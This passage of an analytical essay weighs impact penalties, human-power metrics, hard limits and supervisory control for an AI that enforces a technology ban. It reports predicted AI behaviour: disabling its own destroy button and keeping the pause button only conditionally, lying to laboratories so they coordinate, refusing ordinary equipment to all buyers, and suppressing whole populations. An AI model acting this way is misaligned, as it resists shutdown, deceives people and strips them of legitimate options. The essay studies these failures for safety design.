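The last row is the most relevant to enforcement. An assistant trained to help with the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that it learned to treat the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant's objective already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing brought little benefit. An enforcer scored only on the ban is more like the first assistant, because other people's activity makes its task harder.

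In some layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there. It had no reason to move the box, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

The researchers then added the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their goals. The worlds were tiny and the simulated people simple, so the percentages don't show how often real enforcement would hurt bystanders. But the results are good evidence that an AI can take power from people its objective leaves out, and that including those people can leave someone else worse off.

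### One person's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed a measure of human power that covers many people from the start. They revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). They wanted increasing human power to be an AI's whole objective. The designers of an AI that enforces a technology ban could instead penalize it for lowering this measure.

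The human power metric has four levels. The lowest is a person's capability C to attain one goal, where a goal is any set of states that the person might want the world to be in:

C = 1 if the goal is attained now; otherwise C = γ × the expected value of C one step later

As in relative reachability, γ is a discount factor, so C is a probability of success that shrinks with delay. The calculation uses a model of how people actually pursue a goal, including their mistakes. The axioms for this level require, among other things, that C is zero only when the goal is out of reach, and that its current value depends only on the probabilities of its possible values one step later. These axioms narrow the choice of formula but don't fully determine it, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one that fits.

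The next level is a person's individual power I, in bits:

I = log₂ (the sum over all possible goals of C^ζ)

The form of I mostly follows from axioms. The order and names of the goals can't matter, every gain in capability must raise I, goals that are equally attainable in two situations can't affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. Together, these axioms imply that I depends on a sum with one term per goal. Under another axiom, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each term must curve upward. Delaying every goal equally must also never change a ranking, so each term must be C raised to a power ζ (zeta) above 1. The logarithm comes from requiring that power in two unrelated areas of life adds up.

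Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. A person with a 50 percent chance of achieving each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

This works well in the three-policy example. Counting only the ten permitted goals, each person loses 0.16 bits under targeted interdiction and 3.17 under blanket suppression. The working range for λ is about 2 to 194, proportionally wider than the original 1.09 to 64.

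The same exponent gives very little protection to goals that are unlikely to succeed. A goal with a 10 percent chance of success contributes 0.01 to the sum, compared with 1 for a certain goal. Much research pursues such unlikely goals, so an enforcer could close a speculative field with almost no penalty. The metric also depends on how finely goals are divided. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

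### Adding up people

The third level combines everyone's individual power into present aggregate power:

P = −log₂ (the sum over all people of 2^(−ξI))

A person with little power adds a lot to the sum, which lowers P. The parameter ξ (xi) controls how much extra weight the formula gives to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 5 bits each have a P of 4. If one has 10 bits and the other none, P is just below 0, although the total is still 10 bits.

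Several axioms resemble those for I: everyone counts alike, a gain for anyone raises P, and people whose power is the same in two situations don't affect the comparison between them. Two more axioms shape the formula. Adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, must raise P. In place of the second, Heitzig and Potham allow an axiom that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

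They first chose ξ = 1 to protect what they call a person's last binary choice. At that value, no gain in power for another person who has 1 bit can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. The revised paper proves more generally that gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 such people can't make up for the loss, which means three people at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. They concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a form of minimal individual rights.

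Awkwardly, the formula gives experts the least protection from an enforcer. Suppose most people have 10 bits and a microbiologist has 14. If the enforcer closes the field, the microbiologist drops to 10 bits, losing 15 of every 16 options. With ξ = 1, this loss counts slightly less than one ordinary person losing a single bit, and with ξ = 2 it counts only a third as much. The penalty for closing microbiology therefore depends mainly on how many of their own goals patients, farmers and other ordinary people can no longer reach.

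P also depends on which people the sum includes. Every additional person lowers P, so if people were removed from the sum when they died, each death would raise P. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human. An enforcer's designers would at least have to keep dead people in the sum, with their power set to 0 bits, so that deaths don't raise P.

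### Adding up time and risk

The top level, long-term power L, combines P across future times and possible futures:

L = −log₂ (the expected value of S^ρ), where S = the sum over future times u of γᵣ^u × 2^(−ηP at time u)

Here γᵣ is the AI's own discount factor, u is the number of steps from now, and η (eta) and ρ (rho) are positive. The axioms allow several forms at this level, including plain sums and averages. Heitzig and Potham chose the ones that penalize uneven power over time and uncertainty about the future.

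Aversion to uncertainty can favor blanket suppression if the forecast includes the violation. Suppose that a violation would leave everyone with 0 bits, that ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and that we consider a single moment in the future. Under targeted interdiction, the ban has a 0.97 chance of holding, and if it holds, everyone keeps 10 bits, or 1,024 certain options. Blanket suppression raises the chance to 0.99. It then scores higher on L as long as it leaves each person at least 48 of their 1,024 options. The futures in which everyone has 0 bits dominate the average, so reducing their probability by 2 percentage points outweighs the loss of 95 percent of everyone's options.

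Designers can avoid this by assuming on both sides of the comparison that everyone obeys the ban, which leaves the violation out of L.

Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could also pursue some other objective with L as a constraint, for example by never letting L fall below its starting value. They warn that there may be no action that satisfies this constraint.

### How an AI using the metric might behave

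Heitzig and Potham worked out what an AI that favors high values of L would do in several simple situations. They proved some of their results for toy models and predicted others without formal analysis.

One prediction is that the AI would be reluctant to give a person the means of harming others, because the victims' losses count for more than the recipient's gain. This reluctance could lead it to withhold even ordinary laboratory equipment from everyone. Suppose that owning a DNA synthesizer gives a person with 10 bits one more bit, and that one buyer in a million would use it to take away all of other people's options. With ξ = 1, the expected harm exceeds the benefit if each attack has at least about 489 victims. An AI that can't tell which buyers would attack would then refuse to supply any of them. Leaving violations of the ban out of L would also prevent this.

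The AI would also limit how many options it offers. In the model, people choose less accurately from longer menus, and the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks what they want. With ζ = 2, this is 147 options when β is 5 and 19 when β is 3. Such a limit is sensible for a household assistant, but an AI enforcing a ban could count removing most of people's options as a gain if its estimate of their competence were low.

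In another toy model, a person has more power with the AI running than without it, and the AI can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would make the loss of its help permanent. In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If there is a real chance that the person will use the destroy button, the AI keeps only the pause button working, and only while the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11. The more people depend on the AI, the lower this limit gets.

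An enforcer that made itself indispensable would therefore be very hard to shut down. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or become corrupted. It would then rate plans that leave people dependent on it as worse.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. For example, an enforcer might tell every laboratory that the others had all accepted a voluntary limit, when most had refused. If the lie led the laboratories to cooperate and achieve more of their goals, their power would increase according to the metric. Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting points for the gap between what people believe about each other's behavior and what the AI's model predicts.

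Other incentives are more helpful. With a single perfectly rational person, for example, the AI provably does at least as well by binding itself to a known plan, because the person can then plan around it. If an AI enforcing a technology ban had the same incentive, it would publish its rules and keep to them.

The only experiment, in the 2025 paper, used a small gridworld with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the metric can produce helpful behavior, but with only one person, the experiment didn't test the formula for adding up people's power.

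### One violator against the population

The formula for P treats violators and innocent people alike, and its aversion to inequality affects how an enforcer would deal with violators. Suppose everyone has 10 bits. Each person then contributes 1/1,024 to the sum when ξ = 1. Taking all of a violator's options raises their contribution to 1, an increase of 1,023/1,024. Taking one bit from an ordinary person raises theirs to 2/1,024, an increase of 1/1,024. Stripping one violator of every option therefore weighs as much as taking one bit from 1,023 people. In general, the number of people is

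(2^(10ξ) − 1) / (2^ξ − 1)

Suppose the enforcer can prevent violations equally well in two ways. It can take every option from each violator, or it can take one bit from everyone in the world, violators included, so that nobody has the means to break the ban. The next table shows how many violators there must be, in a population of 8 billion, before the metric ranks the second policy higher.

| ξ | People losing one bit who weigh as much as one violator losing everything | Violators needed for suppression to rank higher |
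|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 7.8 million |
| 2 | 349,525 | about 22,900 |
| 3 | about 153 million | 53 |

Bostrom's estimate implied over 8,000 would-be mass destroyers. At exactly 8,000, the metric favors treating the violators harshly when ξ is 1 or 2 and suppressing everyone when ξ is 3. Stronger protection for the weakest person thus makes blanket suppression more likely, because the weakest person here is a violator whom the enforcer has locked up. The suppression isn't very mild, since losing one bit means losing half of one's options.

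The result also depends on how many bits people have to begin with. If a more detailed list of goals gave everyone 20 bits, and a person with no choices still had 0, one violator would weigh as much as 1,048,575 people even with ξ = 1. Suppression would then rank higher once there were about 7,600 violators, fewer than Bostrom's estimate. A technical decision about how to describe goals could therefore change how the enforcer treats the whole population.

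Giving less weight to a violator's loss would break the rule that everyone counts alike, and it would again give the enforcer an incentive to label more people as suspects.

### Blocking the act and leaving the person free

The conflict arises because the first policy takes everything from the violator. An enforcer usually needs to prevent only one act, for example by refusing to fill an order for the pathogen's DNA. The violator can still breed crops, change jobs or move abroad. The next table compares ways to treat a violator who starts with 10 bits.

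| What the enforcer does to the violator | Options left | Equivalent number of people losing one bit, ξ = 1 | The same, ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only the banned act | 1,023 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Takes 1 bit | 512 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes 5 bits | 32 | 31 | 341 |
| Takes 9 bits | 2 | 511 | 87,381 |
| Takes all 10 bits | 1 | 1,023 | 349,525 |

Blocking the banned act removes one of the violator's 1,024 options and hardly changes their power. Even if the enforcer blocks it for all 8 billion people, the total loss is about a thousandth of what it would be if everyone lost one bit of power. If the protected goals exclude the banned act, as they should, the loss is zero.

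Some violators will keep looking for other ways to break the ban, so the enforcer may have to restrict them further. The table shows that the last few options matter most. With ξ = 2, confinement that leaves a person 32 options weighs about a thousandth as much as confinement that leaves none, so the penalty gives the enforcer a strong reason to let prisoners study, work and see their families. If barring violators from every laboratory takes no more than one bit from each of them, the metric ranks that above taking one bit from everyone, however many violators there are, as long as some people are innocent.

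## Setting the weight, or replacing it with a hard limit

In the three-policy example, any λ between 1.09 and 64 made targeted interdiction the enforcer's best choice. That range applies when keeping the ban is worth 100 points, but a more dangerous technology could justify a much larger number. The next table changes only this number.

| Points for keeping the ban | Doing nothing | Targeted interdiction | Blanket suppression | λ must be above | λ must be below |
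|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 92 | 98 | 1.09 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,695 | 9,899 | 37 | 7,390 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 969,995 | 989,999 | 3,637 | 739,990 |

When the ban is worth 10,000 points, a λ of 2 or 10 no longer prevents blanket suppression. Suppression makes the ban 2 percentage points more likely to hold. That gain is now worth 200 points instead of 2, while the loss suppression causes is still 6.0 units. With λ fixed at 10, the enforcer switches to blanket suppression once the ban is worth more than 2,550 points.

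A λ of 50 would work in the first two rows, so designers can be quite wrong about the stakes and still choose a usable weight. But no single λ works in both the first row and the last. Designers could tie λ to the stakes by setting it to one tenth of the points for keeping the ban. That gives 10, 1,000 and 100,000 for the three rows, and each value works in its row. The designers would then have to update λ whenever they learned that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought.

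Tying λ to the stakes, though, has the odd implication that a lost vaccine project becomes a hundred times worse because the pathogen is deadlier. If the designers believe that the ban is worth 10,000 points and a unit of lost ability only 10, then blanket suppression gains 204 points over targeted interdiction and loses 55 through its greater harm to people's abilities, so it is the right choice by their own numbers. A fixed λ is a mistake only if they would reject suppression even at those stakes. They might reject it because they don't trust a forecast that suppression is 2 percentage points more reliable, or because they think some losses are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Either reason suggests using a hard limit instead of a weighted penalty.

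### Finding the weight by trial

Naiff and Goel describe an apparently safe way to tune the weight. The designer starts with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowers it until the agent completes its task. This works in the three-policy example, where the enforcer switches from doing nothing to targeted interdiction once λ drops below 64.

Naiff and Goel point out that a safe and effective middle range might not exist, or might shift. People also might not notice that they had left the range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. In the example, an enforcer whose targeted interdiction has a measured loss above 5.05 goes straight from doing nothing to blanket suppression, so people would see no sign of success before the disaster.

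Slow tuning also takes patience. One reason a critic might doubt this kind of penalty, according to Turner's *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, is that competition encourages people to cut corners on safety, and the first person to allow the AI too much impact, or to remove the penalty entirely, "ends the game". If several governments ran enforcers, the least patient government would set the effective weight for everyone.

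### Raising the weight after a loss

The weight could also adjust itself. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, proposed a rule for changing a system's caution after each decision. If a larger λ means more caution, the rule is

new λ = old λ + η × (observed loss − target loss)

Here the loss is a number between 0 and 1, and η (eta) is the step size. A loss above the target makes the system more cautious, and a loss below it makes the system bolder. Lekeufack and colleagues proved that after t decisions

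average loss ≤ target loss + (D/η + K)/t

where D is how far the starting λ was from a safe value, and K is how many steps a safe value may need before it brings the losses down. The last term shrinks toward zero over time. The proof assumes nothing about how the world works, and holds even if an opponent chooses the events. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses the same rule to set the weight on an AUP-style penalty for AI agents.

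Suppose the ban is worth 10,000 points, λ starts at 2, and someone measures people's losses every month. We count the 6.0 units from blanket suppression as a loss of 1, so the 0.5 units from targeted interdiction count as 0.083. The target is 0.1 and η is 5. Each month of blanket suppression raises λ by 4.5, so the enforcer uses blanket suppression for eight months, until λ passes 37, and then switches to targeted interdiction.

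But the loss is then slightly below the target, so λ drifts down again until, after 11 months, it falls below 37.1 and the enforcer suppresses everything for another month. In the long run it does this in about one month out of 55, which brings the average loss to exactly 0.1. A larger η shortens the first eight months but doesn't change this proportion. The designers could stop the drift by setting the target at exactly 0.083, but they would have to know that number in advance. With a target below 0.083, λ would keep rising until the enforcer sometimes stopped enforcing the ban.

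One month of suppression every few years might be tolerable if everything reopened afterwards. But if that month destroys a field that takes 30 years to rebuild, raising λ the next month won't restore it. The guarantee would also be nearly useless, because it requires a setting that reliably makes losses low within K steps. Here K would be at least 360 months, so the guarantee wouldn't limit losses for the first 30 years. If nobody can ever rebuild the field, there may be no such setting. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe option isn't guaranteed to exist in general.

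The rule fails differently when losses appear late. If the enforcer closes every undergraduate course in microbiology, the shortage of scientists may take ten years to show. If the measured loss is zero until then, λ falls by 0.5 every month, or 60 points over the decade, which makes the enforcer more willing to impose bans while the damage is building up.

An experiment by Lekeufack and colleagues shows the danger of relying on an average. They simulated a robot crossing a busy plaza, using recorded movements of real pedestrians, and adjusted its caution so that its average distance from the nearest person would be at least 2 meters. With step sizes of 100 or more, it crossed without hitting anyone. With a step size of 50, its average distance was 3.3 meters, above the target, but it still hit someone because it adapted too slowly. The rule is much better suited to their example of a factory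 robot that may drop up to 5 percent of the items it grabs, because each dropped item is a small loss that the robot can observe at once.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that does its learning beforehand, in a simulator or on past data. It picks the boldest setting whose average loss over n trial cases is at most

target − (1 − target)/n

With a target of 0.1 and 100 trials, the average must be at most 0.091, so targeted interdiction qualifies. With 50 trials, the limit drops to 0.082 and targeted interdiction narrowly fails. This version avoids experimenting on real people, but its guarantee holds only if the real case resembles the trial cases in a precise statistical sense. That is hard to arrange when nobody has used the technology yet and people will change their methods once enforcement begins.

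### A hard limit on loss

A hard limit, L, replaces the weight that trades off enforcement against lost abilities. The enforcer picks the highest-scoring policy among those whose measured loss is at most L.

| Limit on loss (L) | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | nothing |
| From 0.5 to just below 6.0 | targeted interdiction |
| 6.0 or more | blanket suppression |

These results are the same whether the ban is worth 100 points or a million, so the designers no longer need to know its value. They only need to know roughly how much loss good enforcement causes and how much suppression causes.

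That insensitivity is also a weakness. If the limit is 0.5 and the loss from targeted interdiction is measured at 0.6, perhaps because of an estimation error, the enforcer stops enforcing the ban, which then has a 40 percent chance of failing, however terrible the pathogen is. A penalty has no such cutoff. At λ = 10, the extra 0.1 units would lower the score of targeted interdiction from 87 to 86, and nothing else would change.

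An enforcer with only a hard limit also has no reason to reduce losses that are already below it. Suppose it has a fourth option, strict licensing of all laboratories, which gives the ban a 0.975 chance of holding, loses 3 points to running costs and causes a loss of 2.9. This scores 94.5, so an enforcer with a limit of 3.0 would choose it over targeted interdiction, which scores 92. Adding a penalty with λ = 10 lowers strict licensing to 65.5 and targeted interdiction to 87, so the enforcer would choose targeted interdiction. If the ban were worth 10,000 points, the same penalty would be too weak to stop the enforcer from choosing strict licensing, but the limit would still rule out blanket suppression. Using both therefore seems better than either alone.

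The limit should cover the total loss since the enforcer started, in every region and under every plan it might carry out. If a limit of 3.0 applied only to the average loss, the enforcer could use blanket suppression with a probability of 45 percent and targeted interdiction otherwise, for an expected loss of just under 3.0. It could also suppress everything in some countries and almost nothing in others. If the limit applied separately to each action, the enforcer could reach blanket suppression in 12 steps of 0.5 units each.

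Lekeufack and colleagues briefly suggest using their rule to adapt the limit, tightening it after losses and loosening it when losses are low. An adaptive limit would have the same problem with irreversible losses as an adaptive weight. If circumstances ever justify a looser limit, for example because violators have made every effective kind of enforcement more intrusive, people outside the enforcer should decide whether to loosen it.

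### Ranking the objectives

Another way to avoid an exchange rate is to rank the objectives, so that no success at a lower one can make up for a failure at a higher one. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for a corrigible AI, which is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The design has five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
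2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact, according to a version of AUP.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi adds the five into one score but makes the gaps between their weights large enough to enforce the ranking. For the last two, the condition is

weight on low impact ÷ weight on the task > 2B/c

Here the task reward always lies between −B and B, and c is the size of the smallest impact that counts. An agent can gain at most 2B from the task, so under this condition the penalty for even the smallest such impact is greater than any possible gain.

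The required ratio depends on the stakes in the same way as λ does. Nayebi's measure averages the change over all goals, so in the three-policy example targeted interdiction has an impact of 0.05 and blanket suppression 0.60. If c is 0.05, the ratio must be above 4,000 when B is 100 and above 400,000 when B is 10,000. The designers have to know the largest possible stakes in advance, but a ratio set for those stakes also preserves the ranking for smaller ones.

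The ranking is too strict for an enforcer. At a ratio of 4,000, the penalty for targeted interdiction is 200 points, far more than the 32 points interdiction gains over doing nothing, so the enforcer would never act. This is less of a problem for the assistant Nayebi has in mind, which can often find an action with no measurable impact. But nearly everything an enforcer does to stop a violator affects other people.

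Nayebi also mentions a version that ignores impact up to a tolerance τ (tau). With τ anywhere from 0.05 to just below 0.60, targeted interdiction counts as having no impact, and the enforcer chooses it. This is almost the same as a hard limit, except when every available policy exceeds the tolerance. A hard limit would then rule out every policy, while the ranking still favors the one that exceeds the tolerance least.

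The other objectives would also help. An enforcer that ranked honesty above its task, for example, would not lie to laboratories to make them cooperate. But Nayebi describes the design as a guide for further work, not a finished solution for current language models. Nayebi also proves that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate these rules, although checking its behavior over a limited number of steps is feasible.

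The designers could also put enforcement first but make it a requirement that the enforcer can fully satisfy. Suppose they require at least a 95 percent chance that the ban holds, and tell the enforcer to meet that requirement with as little loss as possible. Targeted interdiction and blanket suppression both qualify, and the enforcer chooses targeted interdiction because it causes less loss. Any requirement above 60 percent and up to 97 percent gives the same result. At 98 percent, only blanket suppression qualifies, so the designers have to avoid demanding near-certainty.

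### Blocking only what leads to the banned act

Engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, when Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control*. Their theory concerns a system, such as a factory, that moves from state to state as events occur. A supervisor watches the events and can disable only some of them, called controllable events. The aim is to keep the system out of forbidden states while disabling as little as possible.

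Suppose a laboratory can be in one of four states.

| State | What the laboratory has | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary equipment | it buys a DNA synthesizer and moves to state 2 (controllable) |
| 2 | a synthesizer | it makes vaccines and stays in state 2, or prints the pathogen's genome and moves to state 3 (both controllable) |
| 3 | a synthesizer and the genome | it assembles the pathogen and moves to state 4 (uncontrollable) |
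| 4 | the pathogen | forbidden |

The supervisor's designers work backwards from the forbidden state, state 4. State 3 is unsafe because an event the supervisor can't control leads from it to state 4. State 2 is safe because the supervisor can disable the only event leading from it to state 3. State 1 is also safe. The supervisor therefore disables printing the pathogen's genome in state 2 and allows everything else, including buying synthesizers and making vaccines.

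If the supervisor can see every event, this procedure gives a single best answer, called the *maximally permissive* supervisor. It allows every sequence of events that any safe supervisor would allow. This comparison doesn't require counting or weighting options, so it avoids many of the difficulties of measuring freedom of choice. Running costs also have no influence here, so the supervisor gains nothing by disabling more events. In the three-policy example, lower running costs accounted for 4 of the 6 points in favor of blanket suppression.

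But maximally permissive enforcement can still be very restrictive. If synthesizers print any sequence without screening, printing the genome becomes uncontrollable. State 2 is then unsafe, and the least restrictive safe policy is blanket suppression, which stops laboratories from buying synthesizers at all. Better control of one step, such as screening built into every synthesizer, can make a broad restriction unnecessary. So can the ability to force events as well as disable them, which *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) studies. For example, if the enforcer could always confiscate the genome before anyone assembled the pathogen, it could let laboratories enter state 3 for legitimate research.

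The basic theory also does not account for probability. State 2 counts as unsafe if there is any chance that a violator will defeat the screening. If a violator could build a synthesizer from ordinary equipment, state 1 would be unsafe too, and no supervisor could keep the laboratory out of state 4. The designers of a real enforcer would still have to choose one number, the probability of failure they will accept, but that is easier to discuss than an exchange rate between pathogens and lost careers.

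### When the enforcer can't see everything

There may be no single best answer when the supervisor can't see some events. As *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* explains, a supervisor can then produce a desired pattern of behavior only if the pattern is both controllable and observable. A pattern is observable, roughly, if the supervisor never has to treat differently two histories that it can't tell apart.

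Suppose that building the pathogen takes both a synthesizer and a copy of its published genome. The enforcer can see and block purchases of synthesizers. It can also take the genome off the internet, but it can't see whether a laboratory has already downloaded it. With full information, it could let each laboratory have either item and then block the other. Without this information, it has two safe choices:

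- Keep the genome offline and let laboratories buy synthesizers.
- Leave the genome online and block all purchases of synthesizers.

The first choice is better for crop breeders and the second is better for virologists who study the genome on a computer. Neither allows everything that the other allows. Allowing everything that either one allows would be unsafe, because a laboratory could download the genome unseen and then buy a synthesizer. There are therefore two best supervisors, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

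*Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) gives a small abstract example of the same failure, in which two valid supervisors combine into an invalid one. It also proves that if the supervisor can't disable any event it can't see, there is a largest solution whenever there is any solution. In the genome example, this would mean the enforcer couldn't take the genome offline. Blocking synthesizers would then be the only safe choice, but crop breeders would lose out.

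Another way to get a unique answer is to apply a stricter test. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) introduces a condition stronger than observability that still holds when two acceptable patterns of behavior are combined, so a largest one always exists. However, the stricter test can reject some supervisors that would have been safe. It also doesn't account for whether crop breeding or virology matters more to people. Settling that requires either the weights a penalty would have placed on protected goals or a decision by the people affected.

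More surveillance would solve the problem in this example, because an enforcer that saw every download could allow more equipment. But people may not want to give up privacy for a wider choice of equipment, and being watched doesn't count as a restriction under the theory.

### Minimal social laws

In supervisory control, a supervisor imposes all the restrictions. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) studies restrictions that agents follow themselves, called social laws, such as the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road. A law is *useful* if the agents can achieve their goals when they all obey it, and *minimal* if no other useful law constrains them less. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz argue that a minimal law leaves each agent the most flexibility to change its behavior when its abilities or goals change, without interfering with the others.

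Like option value, this is a reason to avoid restrictions that nobody currently objects to. The usefulness test also protects goals directly. Suppose a useful law must leave people at least a 0.80 chance of achieving each permitted goal. In the three-policy example, a rule against printing the pathogen's genome then qualifies, but a rule against all DNA synthesis doesn't.

Several laws can be minimal, just as several supervisors can be best. For example, a law to drive on the left restricts people no more than a law to drive on the right. Measuring constraint also raises the old question of how to count, because one rule against "unlicensed synthesis" may restrict people more than a hundred rules against particular sequences. In *Choosing social laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) consider simple laws as well as minimal ones. These two aims can conflict in a technology ban, because an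 exception for every harmless use makes the law less restrictive but harder to understand and obey.

### Whether a neutral measure is possible

All these methods, except the purely structural ones, need a measure of loss. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that any measure of an AI's impact can be objective, safe and useful at once. Shah calls a measure objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it would prevent every catastrophe, and useful if it would still let the AI do valuable work. Shah hasn't proved that such a measure is impossible, but wants anyone who proposes a measure to explain how it avoids this problem.

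The argument is that the same physical change can be harmless or catastrophic depending on what people care about. If people had valued being the best at board games above almost everything else, a program that beat the world champion at Go would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values would have to forbid the program in both that world and ours, or allow it in both.

The objection applies clearly to an enforcer. Closing a laboratory that makes vaccines may shut as many rooms and put as many scientists out of work as closing one that makes the pathogen, so a neutral measure would penalize both equally. Exempting the banned goal from the penalty already requires a judgment about which abilities people should have, so a workable penalty for an enforcer can't be neutral.

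Victoria Krakovna, interviewed for AXRP (2021), largely agreed with Shah but didn't think the measure had to be neutral. Designers could include human preferences in the weights on different options or in the way the measure describes the world. Krakovna discussed Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This might matter if the water is special but not if it's ordinary, and the robot can't tell which it is without knowing something about what people want.

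This reply raises the question of why designers who can teach an AI human preferences would still need a separate penalty. Krakovna was unsure that the penalty would be easier to get right than the full set of human values, but suggested that it would be easier to inspect. That is an advantage in an AI that enforces a ban, because citizens and courts could read a list of protected goals and object to what it leaves out.

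Naiff and Goel give other reasons to think that impact is easier to learn than values. People who disagree about whether an act is good often agree that its impact is large. Naiff and Goel note that Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland had a large impact. If people disagree about an act's impact, designers can conservatively count it as high if anyone thinks it is. Naiff and Goel also argue that overestimating impact is safer than underestimating it, because an overestimate only makes the AI do less than it could.

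These arguments work better for a household robot than for an enforcer. If anyone's opinion is enough to classify an act as high-impact, a single violator could get every inspection classified that way. Overestimating the loss from targeted interdiction isn't safe either, because it could stop enforcement altogether.

Turner replied to Shah that people had made similar predictions before, and that it is easy to mistake "I don't see how to do this" for "nobody can do this". Turner also relied on the idea that abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. The gridworld experiments support this idea to some extent, but it helps little in separating vaccine research from pathogen research, which depend on nearly all the same resources.

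Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt, which Turner included in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Christiano wanted AI systems to help with large tasks in a fast-changing world, including enforcing agreements to avoid technological risks, and asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would have more impact than the intended ones. Enforcing a ban successfully could change history as much as a disaster would. A penalty on lost abilities partly answers this, because it measures what people can no longer do rather than how much the world has changed.

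Christiano described one situation where low impact would be the right aim. People already have the technology to transform the world radically, have all decided not to use it, and mainly worry about doing so by accident. He thought this situation was quite unlikely to arise. It is close to that of a society where nearly everyone accepts a technology ban.

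## Whether the loss of human capability can be measured

In the three-policy example, the enforcer knew that blanket suppression reduces people's ability by 6.0 units and that targeted interdiction reduces it by 0.5. In reality, someone would have to estimate both numbers, and a bad enough estimate would change what the enforcer does.

### How much error the penalty can tolerate

At λ = 2, targeted interdiction scores 92 − 1 = 91. Blanket suppression scores 98 minus twice its estimated loss, so it wins if the estimate falls below 3.5. The penalty therefore works until someone understates the loss from blanket suppression by about 42 percent. At λ = 10, the estimate would have to fall below 1.1, an understatement of about 82 percent. In general,

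largest tolerable understatement = 11/12 − 1/λ

so no weight tolerates an understatement of more than about 92 percent. A high weight also leaves less room for the opposite mistake, which is to overstate the loss from targeted interdiction.

| λ | Tolerable understatement of the loss from blanket suppression | Tolerable overstatement of the loss from targeted interdiction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 6 times the true loss |
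| 6 | 75% | 10 times |
| 10 | 82% | 6.4 times |
| 30 | 88% | 2.1 times |
| 60 | 90% | 1.07 times |

With a weight between about 6 and 10, the estimates can be quite poor as long as they show that blanket suppression is much worse than targeted interdiction. These margins depend on the invented numbers and would shrink if the ban were worth more points and λ stayed the same.

### Estimating what people could do

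Calculating the loss of human capability exactly requires a model of every situation people might be in and everything they might do there. Someone who chooses one of 10 actions each day has 10³⁰ possible sequences of actions over 30 days. The human power metric also requires a model of the world, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* notes that a penalty on delayed effects requires a simulator or model to forecast them. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts.

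The simplest method is to simulate what might happen next and measure how much the results differ. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used this method in *AvE* to train an assistant for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. From each situation, the computer played out 10 random sequences of actions and calculated the variance of the lander's final positions. The assistant shared the controls with the player but couldn't see the landing site, and it received a small bonus for situations with a high variance. Twenty people played 50 rounds with this assistant and 50 with one that had no bonus. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it.

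When the researchers set the weight on the bonus too high, the assistant kept the lander's options open by overriding the player and hovering, which prevented the player from using any of those options.

Variance has a more basic fault as a measure of control, because outcomes also vary by chance. If a licensing office granted permits at random, variance would show little or no loss of control, as would a simple count of possible outcomes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes the same amount of noise in every situation.

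Contrastive learning can separate a person's control over what happens from chance. A neural network is trained on records of what a person did and what happened later. For each record, it learns to score the true later situation above later situations taken from other records. It does this both with and without information about the person's action, and the difference between the two scores estimates how much the action mattered. For the researcher who orders one of four enzymes, knowing the order raises the chance of predicting what arrives from 1 in 4 to certainty, which gives the same 2 bits as before. If the enzyme that arrives is random, knowing the order doesn't help, and the estimate is 0.

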